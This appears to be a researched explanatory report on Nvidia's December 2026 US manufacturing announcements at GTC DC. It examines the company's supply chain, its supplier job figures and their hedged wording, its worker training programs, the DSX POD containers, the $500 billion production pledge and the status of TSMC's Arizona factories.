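# Nvidia's December 2026 expansion of US manufacturing and its economic case to Washington

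## How AI computers are made and what GTC DC is

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors and complete computer systems for artificial intelligence (AI). It started in California in 1993 and first grew by selling graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that draw video game images by doing many small calculations at once. Training neural networks uses the same kind of arithmetic. By late 2026, more than 90% of the company's revenue came from data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. Nvidia calls a data center that trains and runs AI models an "AI factory".

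In the first week of December 2026, Nvidia presented an economic argument about production, jobs and growth at GTC DC, the Washington edition of its developer conference. On December 1 it announced that it was working with suppliers to make more computing systems and components in the United States, and that data center investment in 2026 could support more than 300,000 American manufacturing jobs. Ian Buck, the vice president in charge of its largest data center customers, gave reporters a figure of 5.5 million US jobs of all kinds. He also credited AI investment with a quarter of the previous year's US economic growth (Takahashi, 2026, *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*).

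### Nvidia's business model

Nvidia runs no factories of its own, a model the industry calls "fabless" because a chip factory is a "fab". According to Nvidia's *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, suppliers carry out every phase of manufacturing, from the silicon wafer to the final test. This spares Nvidia the cost and risk of owning plants and lets it concentrate on design, quality control and marketing. Of its roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 worked in research and development and the other 11,000 in sales, marketing, operations and administration. The manufacturing jobs Nvidia talks about are therefore almost all at other companies.

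Nvidia is more involved with its suppliers than the word "contractor" suggests. Debora Shoquist, who runs its operations, compared the job to a matchmaker's in Nvidia's *How the World's Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026). A supplier needs the technical skill, the money to expand quickly and a willingness to build something new. When one of these is missing, Nvidia sometimes invests in the supplier. It invested in Coherent and Lumentum, two makers of optical parts that had the technology but not the capital to build plants for the volume Nvidia wanted.

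Nvidia also orders far in advance. Its supply commitments had reached $390 billion by November 2026, up from $279 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Some of that spending reserves factory space that does not exist yet. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers for capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028. A customer with commitments this large presumably has some say over where its suppliers build. But the suppliers own the factories and employ the workers, so it is hard to say how far Nvidia is responsible for a new American plant.

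Manufacturing also accounts for the smaller part of what customers pay. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. The direct cost of its products was therefore roughly $29 billion, most of it presumably payments to suppliers. The rest of the revenue covered research, other running costs, taxes and a large profit. Any figure for "dollars of production" depends heavily on whether it counts the price of the finished system or only what the factories earn for making it.

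### One rack, step by step

Nvidia sells its large systems as racks, cabinets of processors, memory, networking and cooling that each work as one computer. The current model, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 GPUs and succeeds the Blackwell generation. Nvidia said in a November 17 release that the model began shipping in volume in the third quarter of the year. A rack goes through about six steps before it is ready to use, and different kinds of firms handle them. Nvidia has named each of the suppliers below.

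| Step | Kind of firm | Suppliers to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | Foundry | TSMC, Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory maker | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung |
| Advanced packaging | Foundry or packaging specialist, plus makers of substrates | TSMC, Amkor, SPIL; Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
| Boards, cables and optical links | Component makers and contract manufacturers | Amphenol, Coherent, Lumentum |
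| Rack assembly and testing | Contract manufacturer | Foxconn (also known as Hon Hai), Wistron, Fabrinet |
| Installation | Builders, electricians and cooling contractors | Depends on the site |

The first step is fabrication, which happens at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry builds up circuits layer by layer on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, which later yields many separate chips. One rack needs GPUs for most of the arithmetic, central processors (CPUs) to direct the work, and switch and network chips to move data. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia relies on two recent generations of manufacturing technology at TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry. Fabrication has no substitute, and few firms can do it. "We need wafers like we need air," Shoquist said, when asked how she sets priorities across the supply chain.

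Memory comes from a separate group of companies. A GPU can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so AI systems use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of thin memory chips stacked with vertical connections through them. The stack sits right next to the processor, which can read from it over thousands of short wires at once. Nvidia sometimes buys memory directly instead of leaving the purchase to its contractors.

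Advanced packaging joins the finished processor and memory chips into a working unit. Nvidia uses a version called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The packaging firm sets the processor and memory stacks side by side on a layer with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small, intricate board that carries power and signals to the rest of the machine. People asking what "made in America" means can easily overlook this step. A processor from an American foundry still needs memory and packaging before it can go into a computer, and those may come from another continent.

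Capacity grows slowly even for the substrate, a minor part of the finished product. Under an agreement Nvidia announced in the November release, the Taiwanese firm Kinsus will raise the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than three and a half times the current level. The expansion is at an existing campus and should start production in the second half of 2027. Kinsus aims to have the full addition in place in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

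Next the packaged processors go onto circuit boards. Inside a rack, the connections between boards are mostly copper. Shoquist gave the example of a cable cartridge from Amphenol, an American connector maker. The cartridge has 1,500 small cable legs and must be made with fewer than one defect per million parts. Amphenol built more than a hundred automated lines to produce it, but at a factory in Vietnam. Over longer distances, between racks, signals travel as light through glass fiber, and firms like Coherent and Lumentum supply the optical parts. Nvidia is now moving the conversion from electricity to light into the same package as the switch chip. Shoquist said this requires entirely new supply chains, with some partners that have never worked in optics.

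A contract manufacturer then assembles the rack by fitting the boards, power supplies, cables and cooling pipes into a cabinet, and tests it as a single machine. Many announcements about US production concern this step. It employs people and takes skill, but the expensive parts arrive already made. Besides whole racks, Nvidia sells subsystems and modules that other manufacturers build into their own machines.

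The last step is installation. A server rack used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that an Nvidia rack of the late Blackwell generation draws about 142 kilowatts. An ordinary room can't supply that much power or remove the heat, so crews have to install heavy electrical equipment and run liquid coolant to the chips. Takahashi reported that Buck told reporters this infrastructure usually takes about six months to build, and much of the December 1 news concerned ways to shorten that time. Installation is also the only step that has to happen at the data center, so electricians have to work there wherever the racks are made.

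### Who buys the racks, and how much they spend

The largest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run enormous data centers for their own products and for rent. They accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to a filing summarized by secwatch.observer. The other $47.5 billion came from specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, and revenue from this group had nearly tripled in a year. Vera Rubin racks were by then reaching both kinds of customer, including Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius.

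Nvidia often sells to middlemen. Its direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that build servers for others, many of them headquartered in Taiwan. Nvidia reports sales by country according to the customer's headquarters, so the figures are a poor guide to where the machines end up and don't show where they were built. In *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, the company estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

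Van Nieuwerburgh adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. The total was about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the five companies' combined cash flow from operations for the first time. These totals cover everything the companies invest at home and abroad, including things like Amazon's warehouses. Buck gave a lower figure at the briefing, $600 billion "in the sector" in 2026. The two figures could be consistent if Buck was counting only AI, or only the United States, but Takahashi's account does not define the sector.

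It helps to see what one site costs. Van Nieuwerburgh's example is a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity over a year as 170,000 American households use. After cooling and other overheads, that leaves enough power for some 1,170 racks of the late Blackwell type. The whole campus costs about $8.2 billion:

- $2.2 billion for the data center building and its equipment
- $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure
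- $5.6 billion for the computing systems

At roughly $4 million each, the racks cost almost $4.7 billion, more than half of the total. Scaled up to one gigawatt, now a common size for announced projects, the total is about $41 billion. The racks' share matters for Nvidia's case because where the racks and their parts are made largely determines how much of the spending reaches American producers.

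Forecasts of investment and demand are very large and deserve some caution. Van Nieuwerburgh projects about $10.3 trillion of US investment from 2025 through 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year, which is a bigger share than the canal, railroad or highway booms took. The projection assumes developers finish 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, and Van Nieuwerburgh also warns of delays and uncertain demand. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in high numbers, put demand for its Blackwell and Rubin systems at $1 trillion or more through 2027 in a March 2026 estimate, double what it had seen a year earlier.

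### What GTC DC is

GTC stands for GPU Technology Conference. The main edition takes place every spring in San Jose, near Nvidia's headquarters, and mixes technical training with product announcements. Nvidia (2026) expected more than 30,000 people from over 190 countries at the March 16–19, 2026 edition and scheduled more than a thousand sessions.

The Washington edition is smaller and is also aimed at policymakers. In October 2025 it offered a little over 70 sessions, on topics such as chip design and quantum computing. Axios' *Nvidia's D.C. moment* (2025) also reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would announce a task force on AI and the future of work there, together with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Nvidia is fairly open about choosing Washington for access to government. For 2026 it invited "public sector professionals, and policymakers" alongside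 developers and researchers, and held policy sessions about cybersecurity and reindustrialization (Nvidia, 2026).

The 2026 event ran from November 30 to December 3, with a day of workshops followed by three days of conference and exhibition. The main venue was the Ronald Reagan Building, a federal building a few blocks from the White House. The theme was how "super intelligence" (SI) speeds up American economic growth and scientific discovery. Here, super intelligence was the Trump administration's new term for AI, which the president had adopted by executive order in September (박, 2026, *트럼프가 강조한 '초지능' 띄우는 엔비디아…젠슨 황은 美 의회로*). The term usually means a machine far more capable than any human. An earlier version of Nvidia's event page used "AI" in the same sentence about growth and discovery.

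That earlier page also listed a keynote by Huang for the afternoon of December 1, but it was no longer on the schedule when the conference opened. Huang was due to appear before congressional committees on the first and last days of the main program. Four vice presidents, including Buck, gave the presentations.

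## What Nvidia announced on December 1, 2026

Nvidia published the press release *NVIDIA and Partners Expand US Manufacturing, Create Jobs and Invest in American Workers* (2026) on the first day of the main conference program. It lists American factories that belong to Nvidia's suppliers and covers training for data center workers, a research facility for mobile networks, software for manufacturers, and a prefabricated data center that Foxconn will build in Houston.

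Much of the factory news was old. Micron, the American memory maker, had raised its US investment plan to $250 billion in July, according to James's *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion* (2026). That month Nvidia also promised Amkor $1.5 billion in advance to expand chip packaging and testing in Arizona, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging* (2026). Even the largest sum in the announcement, a plan by Nvidia and its partners to produce up to $500 billion of computing infrastructure in the United States, dates from April 2025. Nextgov's *NVIDIA announces plans for fully US-manufactured AI supercomputers* (2025) gave the timeline then as four years. In a handout about its American operations, Nvidia called the same $500 billion a commitment and omitted "up to".

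On December 1, Nvidia added job figures for each supplier, alongside a national total of more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs. It also named Houston as the first place where the new prefabricated data centers will be built.

### The suppliers' factories and their job figures

Nvidia named seven suppliers in the summary at the top of the release and two more, SLB and Crusoe, further down. The Chinese technology site IT Home listed the job figures for all nine in *英伟达联合供应链伙伴扩大美国制造* (2026).

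| Partner | Site, with investment where given | Product | Jobs | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micron | Idaho, New York and Virginia; over $250 billion | Memory chips and research | Over 90,000 | Supported |
| Texas Instruments | Seven factories in Texas and Utah; over $60 billion | Chips | Over 60,000 | Supported |
| TSMC | First three factories in Arizona | Chips | 6,000 | Planned |
| Amkor | Peoria, Arizona, in two phases | Advanced packaging | Over 3,500 | Planned |
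| Corning | Three new US factories | Optical connections | Over 3,000 | Planned |
| SLB | Shreveport, Louisiana | Modular data center structures and cooling | Nearly 1,800 | Existing |
| Wistron | Fort Worth, Texas | Computing systems | Over 500 | Existing |
| Lumentum | Greensboro, North Carolina | Optical components | Over 400 | Planned, partly retained |
| Crusoe | Tulsa, Oklahoma | Switchgear, cabinets and other electrical equipment | Over 300 | Existing |
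| Crusoe | Brighton, Colorado | Modular data centers | Over 200 | Planned |

The figures add up to about 165,700, but they don't all measure the same thing. Only some 2,600 are clearly jobs that people already hold. Most of those are at SLB, an oilfield services company that also makes data center equipment, and the rest are at Wistron's computer plant and the Tulsa factory of Crusoe, a data center developer. TSMC has presumably filled some of its 6,000 positions, but its figure covers all three factories and does not separate filled jobs from future ones.

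Another 13,100 or so are jobs that companies expect at their own sites. Some of these figures cover more than new factory jobs. Lumentum's 400 include existing jobs that the new factory will keep, so the gain is smaller than 400. Crusoe's 200 in Colorado cover both a factory and the first data centers it produces.

The remaining 150,000, nine tenths of the total, are jobs that Micron's and Texas Instruments' investments would "support". A supported job is one attributed to some spending in a model, and it may be at the company doing the spending, at one of its suppliers, or at a restaurant where chip workers eat.

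TSMC's figure suggests that most of the 150,000 jobs are not on the factory floor. TSMC counts only direct manufacturing jobs and expects 6,000 at three factories, or 2,000 each. At that rate, Texas Instruments' seven factories would employ 14,000, less than a quarter of the 60,000. Chip factories differ in size and staffing, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. The two big figures also imply different levels of investment per job, about $1 million at Texas Instruments and about $2.8 million at Micron. Memory factories may cost more per worker, or the two companies may have counted different things.

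The job estimate for Micron's investment also changed between July and December. In July, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Trump celebrates $250B Micron investment* that the $250 billion would "create" 100,000 American jobs in New York, Idaho and Virginia. In December, Nvidia wrote that the same sum would "support" "over 90,000" jobs in those states. The lower number may come from an earlier plan, since Micron had just raised its total from $200 billion (ANI, *Micron Boosts US Investment to $250 Billion, Trump Says*, 2026).

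Another reason not to rely on the sum is that it could count the same person twice if the largest figures include suppliers. James gives the example of GlobalWafers, whose plant in Sherman, Texas, is the only one in America that makes blank 300-millimeter wafers. Micron invested $500 million in the plant and signed a ten-year supply deal. A worker there could count toward Micron's jobs, and also toward Texas Instruments' if that company buys wafers from the same plant.

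The December list also leaves out Coherent, another company in Sherman, which makes optical parts for Nvidia's systems. In mid-2026 Nvidia wrote on its blog about a Coherent expansion that was to create 1,000 jobs, more than several of the partners on the list.

Many of the jobs would exist without AI. Micron's memory goes into phones and ordinary computers, and Texas Instruments sells chips for cars and industrial machines. Nvidia can fairly call both companies suppliers, but not all of their American expansion is due to demand for AI computers.

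### The wording of the 300,000 claim

In the body, Nvidia wrote that "projected U.S. data center investment in 2026 could support" 300,000 jobs. That total is not the sum of the suppliers' jobs, and Nvidia did not present it as one. But a quick reader could easily take it that way from the summary, where Nvidia wrote that its partners "are opening new factories and contributing to over 300,000 American manufacturing jobs".

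These are quite different claims. In the summary, the suppliers' new factories seem to be producing the jobs now. In the body, the jobs come from all 2026 spending on American data centers, including buildings with no Nvidia equipment, and the claim relies on a projection and is qualified with "could". The subtitle makes an intermediate claim, that the collaborations "contribute" to a buildout that "could support" the jobs.

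The figures also cover different periods. The 300,000 jobs relate to one year of spending, while the factories on the list will take years to build and fill. A packaging plant that opens later adds nothing to 2026 production, though its construction employs people in the meantime. Wistron's 500 workers, who assemble computers that customers are installing now, probably belong in the 300,000, but most of Micron's 90,000 probably don't. The suppliers' figures therefore aren't a partial count of the 300,000, and the difference of 134,300 doesn't measure how many jobs are missing from the list.

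Nvidia's source for the number is a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The body of the release links to it from the words "more than." The brief is a better basis than a company estimate, and it also explains the release's cautious wording there. The summary leaves out both the source and the caution.

The jobs claim lost some of its hedging as it was repeated. 每经网's *英伟达宣布与合作伙伴拟在美国生产最高5000亿美元先进计算基础设施* (2026), a short item from a Chinese business news site, reported that data center investment "will" support the jobs. It also presented the $500 billion production plan as part of the same buildout, although the investment covers one year and the production plan covers several. IT Home kept the "could" in its text, but its headline credited the suppliers' expansion with "providing" more than 300,000 jobs. Ian Buck seems to have been just as definite at his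 press briefing. In Takahashi's paraphrase, Buck said Nvidia would introduce partners for AI factories, "which provides more than 300,000 Americans with jobs". The paraphrase omits both "could" and "manufacturing".

Nvidia's executives do not always make clear what they mean by a manufacturing job. In the release, Nick Parker, the chief commercial officer, spoke of "the electricians who power a new factory" as well as the technicians who assemble systems in it. At a groundbreaking ceremony earlier in the year, according to DataCenterNews, Jensen Huang credited the return of manufacturing with hundreds of thousands of American jobs, said most of them were in manufacturing plants, and then listed electricians, construction workers, designers and technicians. Official statistics usually count an electrician who wires a new factory under construction. That work ends when the building is finished,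 while an assembly job can last as long as the factory has orders.

### What Ian Buck told reporters

Buck's briefing covered more than the release. "Super intelligence is here, and it's reindustrializing America," he told reporters. He said billions of dollars were going into each layer of the "five-layer cake," Nvidia's model of the AI industry, which has energy at the bottom and applications at the top.

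Besides the 300,000, the $600 billion of investment and the quarter of US growth, Takahashi reported Buck's broader claims that data centers supported over 5.5 million US jobs and that super intelligence had added one million net new jobs since mid-2023.

Buck's job claims measure different things and are not parts of one total. The 5.5 million figure covers data centers in general, which have existed for decades and also run email, banking and video streaming, so most of those jobs can't be a product of the AI boom. The figure also counts jobs "supported" by data centers, which is a broad term.

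The claim of one million net new jobs is the most ambitious, although the number is smaller. "Net new" means that total employment is a million higher than it would have been without AI, after subtracting jobs that AI replaced and workers who moved from other employers. A company can count its own hires, but a net figure has to be estimated by comparison with a hypothetical economy without AI, so it depends heavily on the assumptions used.

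Nvidia had cited a much smaller job number in the mid-2026 blog post that mentioned Coherent. Public First, a research consultancy, estimated that infrastructure with Nvidia chips was supporting over 100,000 jobs, including electricians, plumbers, construction workers and jobs in the supply chain. That estimate could be consistent with the December numbers, because it covers only Nvidia-powered infrastructure. But Nvidia supplies a large share of the expensive equipment in AI data centers, and readers would have little idea how to reconcile 100,000 jobs with the 5.5 million cited in December.

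### Training for data center workers

Nvidia was more specific about some of its training programs than about the job totals. Six colleges and universities plan to try out its courses with students and working adults: Alcorn State, Delaware State, Houston City College, Miami Dade College, Miles College and North Carolina A&T. Nvidia says related programs have already reached nearly 250,000 people in the United States, though "reached" could mean anything from passing an exam to opening an online lesson.

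Nvidia is also launching two certifications for people who build and maintain data centers. They cover power, cooling, rack installation, high-density cabling and troubleshooting, according to *輝達攜台積電、鴻海、緯創擴大美國AI製造* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The new credentials are needed mostly because of liquid cooling. A technician who has spent years in offices or older data centers may never have connected a coolant line to a computer, and a badly fitted line could damage an expensive Nvidia rack.

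The most concrete plan is a pilot with Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the electricians' union branch for the Washington area. In its first year, it should give about 6,000 qualified electricians specialized data center training and 2,400 apprentices an introduction to advanced computing. The total of about 8,400 trainees is more than three times the number of jobs on the suppliers' list that clearly exist already.

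They aren't new jobs, however. The electricians are already qualified and the apprentices are already in training, so the program would mainly prepare them for a different kind of site. It could still raise employment if a shortage of trained electricians is holding up construction. It could also help the workers if data center work pays better or lasts longer than their current work.

Adaptive Construction Solutions, which runs apprenticeships, plans to add Nvidia's courses to its registered programs. A registered apprenticeship combines a paid job with instruction, follows standards that a government agency has approved, and ends with a credential that other employers recognize. This seems the most likely of the programs to bring newcomers into the trade. Neither IT Home nor 自由時報 reports the number of apprentices or a budget for any of the training.

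The programs benefit Nvidia by training more people to handle its equipment, which customers can't use until it is installed. Buck presented the courses as a way to teach people to install racks, fix cabling and maintain power systems. Workers get a skill that is in demand for now. How easily they can use it in other jobs depends on how much of each course covers electricity and cooling in general rather than Nvidia's products.

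### Colosseum 2.0

Nvidia and Northeastern University, in Boston, also plan a large test facility for 6G, the generation of mobile networks that will follow 5G. The name Colosseum comes from an earlier machine that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, built for a contest in which radio networks had to learn to share the airwaves without a human assigning frequencies. That machine was an emulator, which imitated how radio signals behave in a real place so that teams could test their radios under the same conditions. It hosted thousands of matches in three years, according to Space War's *World's Most Powerful RF Emulator to Become National Wireless Research Asset* (2019), and the contest had a $2 million grand prize.

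The new version would put AI at the center of the network. *英伟达与美国东北大学计划建设6G超算测试平台* (2026), from the Chinese technology news service 钛媒体, describes a cluster of Blackwell-generation GB300 NVL72 racks for training models and running simulations. Nvidia would also supply its Aerial RAN Computer, a machine for the radio access network, which connects phones to the rest of a mobile network. Researchers would first try an idea on a digital twin, a detailed software copy of a real system, and then on live wireless equipment.

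Nvidia says researchers could simulate the US wireless network in two minutes and check a new model on a real network within hours or days, where the usual process can take months. These are targets for a facility that doesn't exist yet. Northeastern expects it to serve up to 3,000 researchers in its first three years of operation. Most of these users would presumably keep their jobs elsewhere, so they shouldn't be included in a job count.

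Some of the software is already in use. Nvidia released its Aerial wireless software as open source about a year earlier, and its open 5G and 6G tools have passed a million downloads, according to Velayutham (2026) in *How NVIDIA Open Source Tools Are Helping Researchers Build Next-Generation 6G Networks*, a post on Nvidia's own blog. Velayutham also reports that adoption rose tenfold over the year. Giving researchers open tools that run best on Nvidia hardware makes sense for the company because it wants mobile operators to buy its computers for their networks, and engineers tend to recommend what they learned on.

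The release says the two partners are "investing" in Colosseum 2.0. 钛媒体 lists the equipment in some detail but gives no investment figure, so the project is hard to compare with anything else in the announcement.

### Software for American factories

The release also covers software that Nvidia supplies to manufacturers, including some that make Nvidia's own products. Wistron used Nvidia's Omniverse software to build a digital twin of its Fort Worth assembly line and check the layout and order of work. For quality control, Wistron combines Nvidia's PhysicsNeMo software with simulation tools from Cadence, which IT Home reports has cut the time for one study from 15 hours to seconds.

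Corning is working with Roboflow, a maker of image recognition software, to inspect fiber-optic cable assemblies. Training an inspection model takes many pictures of defects, but a good factory produces few defects, so the companies use Nvidia software to generate artificial pictures. Corning's optical division is also testing a Rockwell Automation assistant that writes code for engineers.

Other examples are less closely related to computer manufacturing. Applied Materials, which makes chip factory equipment, uses Nvidia's libraries to predict how materials will behave before it pays for physical experiments. Its simulations run up to ten times as fast as on CPUs alone. Boom, an aircraft company, is using GPU-accelerated software to design gas turbines for advanced computing facilities. Caterpillar is putting Nvidia-based AI into construction machines and its own factories, and Applied Intuition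 uses Nvidia libraries to develop software for self-driving cars.

Nvidia presents all this as help for American manufacturing, and it may well be. Labor costs more in Texas than in many of the other places where Nvidia's suppliers have factories, and software that reduces mistakes and wasted hours makes a Texas plant easier to justify. But the same software lets a factory produce more with fewer workers. The United States still gains jobs if the plant would otherwise have gone abroad, but if it would have opened in Texas anyway, automation probably reduces the number of jobs. This part of the release therefore supports the claim about expanding production better than the one about jobs.

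### The containers that Foxconn will build in Houston

The most important new product in the announcement is the DSX POD, a reference design for an AI factory inside shipping containers. Nvidia supplies the detailed plan, and other companies build from it. Foxconn will be the first to manufacture a DSX POD, at its Houston campus, using Vera Rubin systems.

The containers hold computing racks, networking equipment, power distribution and liquid cooling. Foxconn assembles and tests these systems in the factory before shipping them, according to DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026). *Nvidia DSX POD leads modular wave* (Tu, 2026) describes the design as a way to move installation, cabling, piping and testing from the data center site to a factory.

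Nvidia introduced the DSX POD in Berlin in October 2026 (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia’s Berlin GTC*), and its news release at the time was about speeding up data centers in Europe. Foxconn displayed its version at a technology event in Taipei at the end of that month. In December, Nvidia presented the same product as part of its American manufacturing, with Houston as the new element.

Houston may not be the only source. More than a dozen companies have signed up to build the design, including Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Schneider Electric and Vertiv, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA DSX POD* (2026). Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said the company would rely on its global production network for large volumes, 自由時報 reported. That leaves room for factories in other countries. Microsoft and Amazon already had prefabricated data centers, though their computing designs, power needs and intended markets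 differ from Nvidia's, according to Chang's *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (2026).

Nvidia promotes the system as fast to deploy, saying a customer can get it running in as little as 14 days, compared with about six months for the usual method. The 14 days begin when the containers arrive at a prepared site, according to 第一财经's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元* (2026). They cover the final connections and any checks left after the factory tests.

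They leave out the time Foxconn needs to build and test the containers, the time to ship them, and the time to prepare the site. Preparing the site presumably means finding land, getting permits, laying foundations and arranging enough electricity and cooling. A new grid connection can take years, and using containers does not make it faster.

The two-week and six-month figures both refer to work at the site. The comparison is fair for that work, but two weeks is not the full time needed to build a data center, because some of the time saved at the site is spent in the factory instead. The advantage is that factory and site work can overlap. Foxconn can assemble the containers while a different crew prepares the ground, whereas in an ordinary project much of the installation has to wait for the building. How much time this saves will depend on what is delaying a particular site. It could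 save months where the customer has power and is waiting for installers, but it may save nothing where the customer is waiting for the utility.

Nvidia also had no customer installations to cite on December 1, because deliveries do not start until early 2027. The phrase "as little as" means 14 days is the best case.

Takahashi reports that Foxconn will build nearly 500 Vera Rubin racks a month in Houston, although it isn't clear whether all of them will go into containers. A 200-megawatt campus of the kind described earlier holds about 1,170 late Blackwell racks, so the factory could fill one in a little over two months and a one-gigawatt campus in about a year. At the earlier price of roughly $4 million a rack, monthly output would be worth around $2 billion. These estimates are approximate because Vera Rubin racks differ from Blackwell racks in price and power use. The $2 billion is also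 the price of the finished machines, which include many parts that Foxconn does not make.

The containers also complicate the jobs argument. Nvidia is training electricians to install racks and cabling in data centers while promoting a product that reduces that work. Both can make sense if construction grows fast enough, and a prepared site still needs plenty of electricians. But each container moves some work from the data center site to a factory, where a fixed team repeating the same task should need fewer hours. Houston gains from this shift, though IT Home's list gives no job figure for the container work, so the size of that gain is hard to estimate.

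## How much of an Nvidia system is made in the United States

In late 2026, no Nvidia rack was made entirely in the United States. TSMC was making some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona, and Wistron was assembling computers in Texas. Memory and advanced packaging still came from Asia, as did the main chips for Vera Rubin, the generation customers were then installing. Nvidia has promised much more American production, up to $500 billion of computing infrastructure.

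### The $500 billion pledge

On April 14, 2025, Nvidia pledged to make AI infrastructure worth "up to half a trillion dollars" in American factories within four years, working with five partners. It aimed to produce AI supercomputers "entirely in the U.S.", according to its announcement, *NVIDIA to Manufacture American-Made AI Supercomputers in US for First Time*. TSMC would make the chips in Phoenix, Amkor and SPIL would package and test them in Arizona, and Foxconn and Wistron would assemble the computers in Houston and Dallas. Nvidia expected mass production at the two Texas plants to ramp up in 12 to 15 months, between April and July 2026. When Nvidia made the pledge, most of its processors came from Taiwan, according to Reuters' *Nvidia to produce AI servers worth up to $500 billion in US*.

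Nvidia's pledge to build "up to" $500 billion of AI gear sets a maximum but no minimum, so even a small amount of production would be consistent with it. *Nvidia says it will build up to $500 billion of AI gear* (Ford and Ludlow, 2025) kept the words "up to", but the White House's *TRUMP EFFECT* (2025) dropped them and described a pledge to produce $500 billion. Nvidia also did not explain whether it would count the price of finished computers or only what American factories earn for their part of the work.

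The figure was still $500 billion in December 2026, but 每经网 and IT Home both report it without a time period. If the original four-year period still applies, Nvidia has until April 2029.

The list of partners has also changed. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网 names TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron, Amkor, Corning, Lumentum and Coherent in *英伟达及合作伙伴计划在美国生产最高5000亿美元AI基础设施*. The last three are new, and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company that was one of the original five, is not listed.

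Nvidia may also be counting more kinds of work toward the total. 东方财富网 describes the plans as covering chip fabrication, packaging, server assembly and the construction of AI data centers. Construction was not part of the April 2025 pledge, and including it would make the target much easier to reach, since builders do that work in the United States anyway. The description may just be a journalist's loose summary, but Nvidia's own phrase in December, "advanced computing infrastructure", doesn't make clear whether construction counts.

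Nvidia does not appear to have published a running total of its US production. IT Home's site-by-site account of the December release lists investments and jobs but no output for any factory. Without output figures, outsiders can't tell whether the pledge is on schedule.

Nvidia's growth has also made its unchanged $500 billion pledge far less ambitious. The pledge averages $125 billion of American production a year over four years, which is nearly as much as the company's revenue of about $130 billion in the fiscal year before April 2025. In the quarter to October 2026, revenue was $115.8 billion. Four years at that rate would bring in about $1.85 trillion, and $500 billion would be 27% of it. The two amounts aren't strictly comparable, because the contract manufacturers add their own charges to the price of a system.

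### TSMC's chips from Arizona

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix has made chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It uses N4, a 4-nanometer-class process. Such names identify generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

N4 suits Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia said in April 2025 that Blackwell had started production in Phoenix, and in October Jensen Huang visited the factory to celebrate the first Blackwell wafer made in the United States. The six-month gap makes some sense, because processing a wafer takes months and a new production line needs testing. But in June, TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cited a Taiwanese newspaper report that the factory had already delivered its first chips for Nvidia, Apple and AMD. The Nvidia chips may have been trial chips or a different product.

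The October wafer showed that the Arizona factory could do the hardest step in making a Blackwell processor. A year later, the factory was supplying some of Nvidia's advanced chips, 권서아 (2026) reported from GTC DC in *엔비디아 부사장 "美 제조업 부흥, 인간·기계 협업에 달렸다"*. Nvidia has not said how many.

By then, Nvidia was moving to Vera Rubin. Nvidia wrote in its November 2026 release on supplier commitments that these systems use TSMC's 5-nanometer and newer 3-nanometer processes. The Rubin GPU is a 3-nanometer chip. N4 belongs to the 5-nanometer family, so TSMC could in principle make some of the less advanced chips in a rack in Arizona. It can't make the GPU there until its second factory opens, about a year after Vera Rubin began shipping in volume.

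The table compares TSMC's earlier targets with the position in December 2026. The older dates come from NIST, the federal agency that published the terms of TSMC's subsidy, and from TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*. The recent dates come from GeekRadar and Chen (2026), *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*.

| Factory | Process | Earlier target for production | Position in December 2026 |
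|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | Early 2024, then first half of 2025 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | 2028 | Building complete; equipment due from late 2026, volume production in second half of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | End of the decade | Equipment due from September 2027; production still due by end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | None given | Site preparation under way by July |
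| Fifth | A newer process | None given | Groundbreaking on December 4; no production date |

TSMC completed the building for its second factory in 2025 but expects volume production in 2027, because it has to install the equipment and get the line to make usable chips consistently. Customers then have to check that their designs work on the line.

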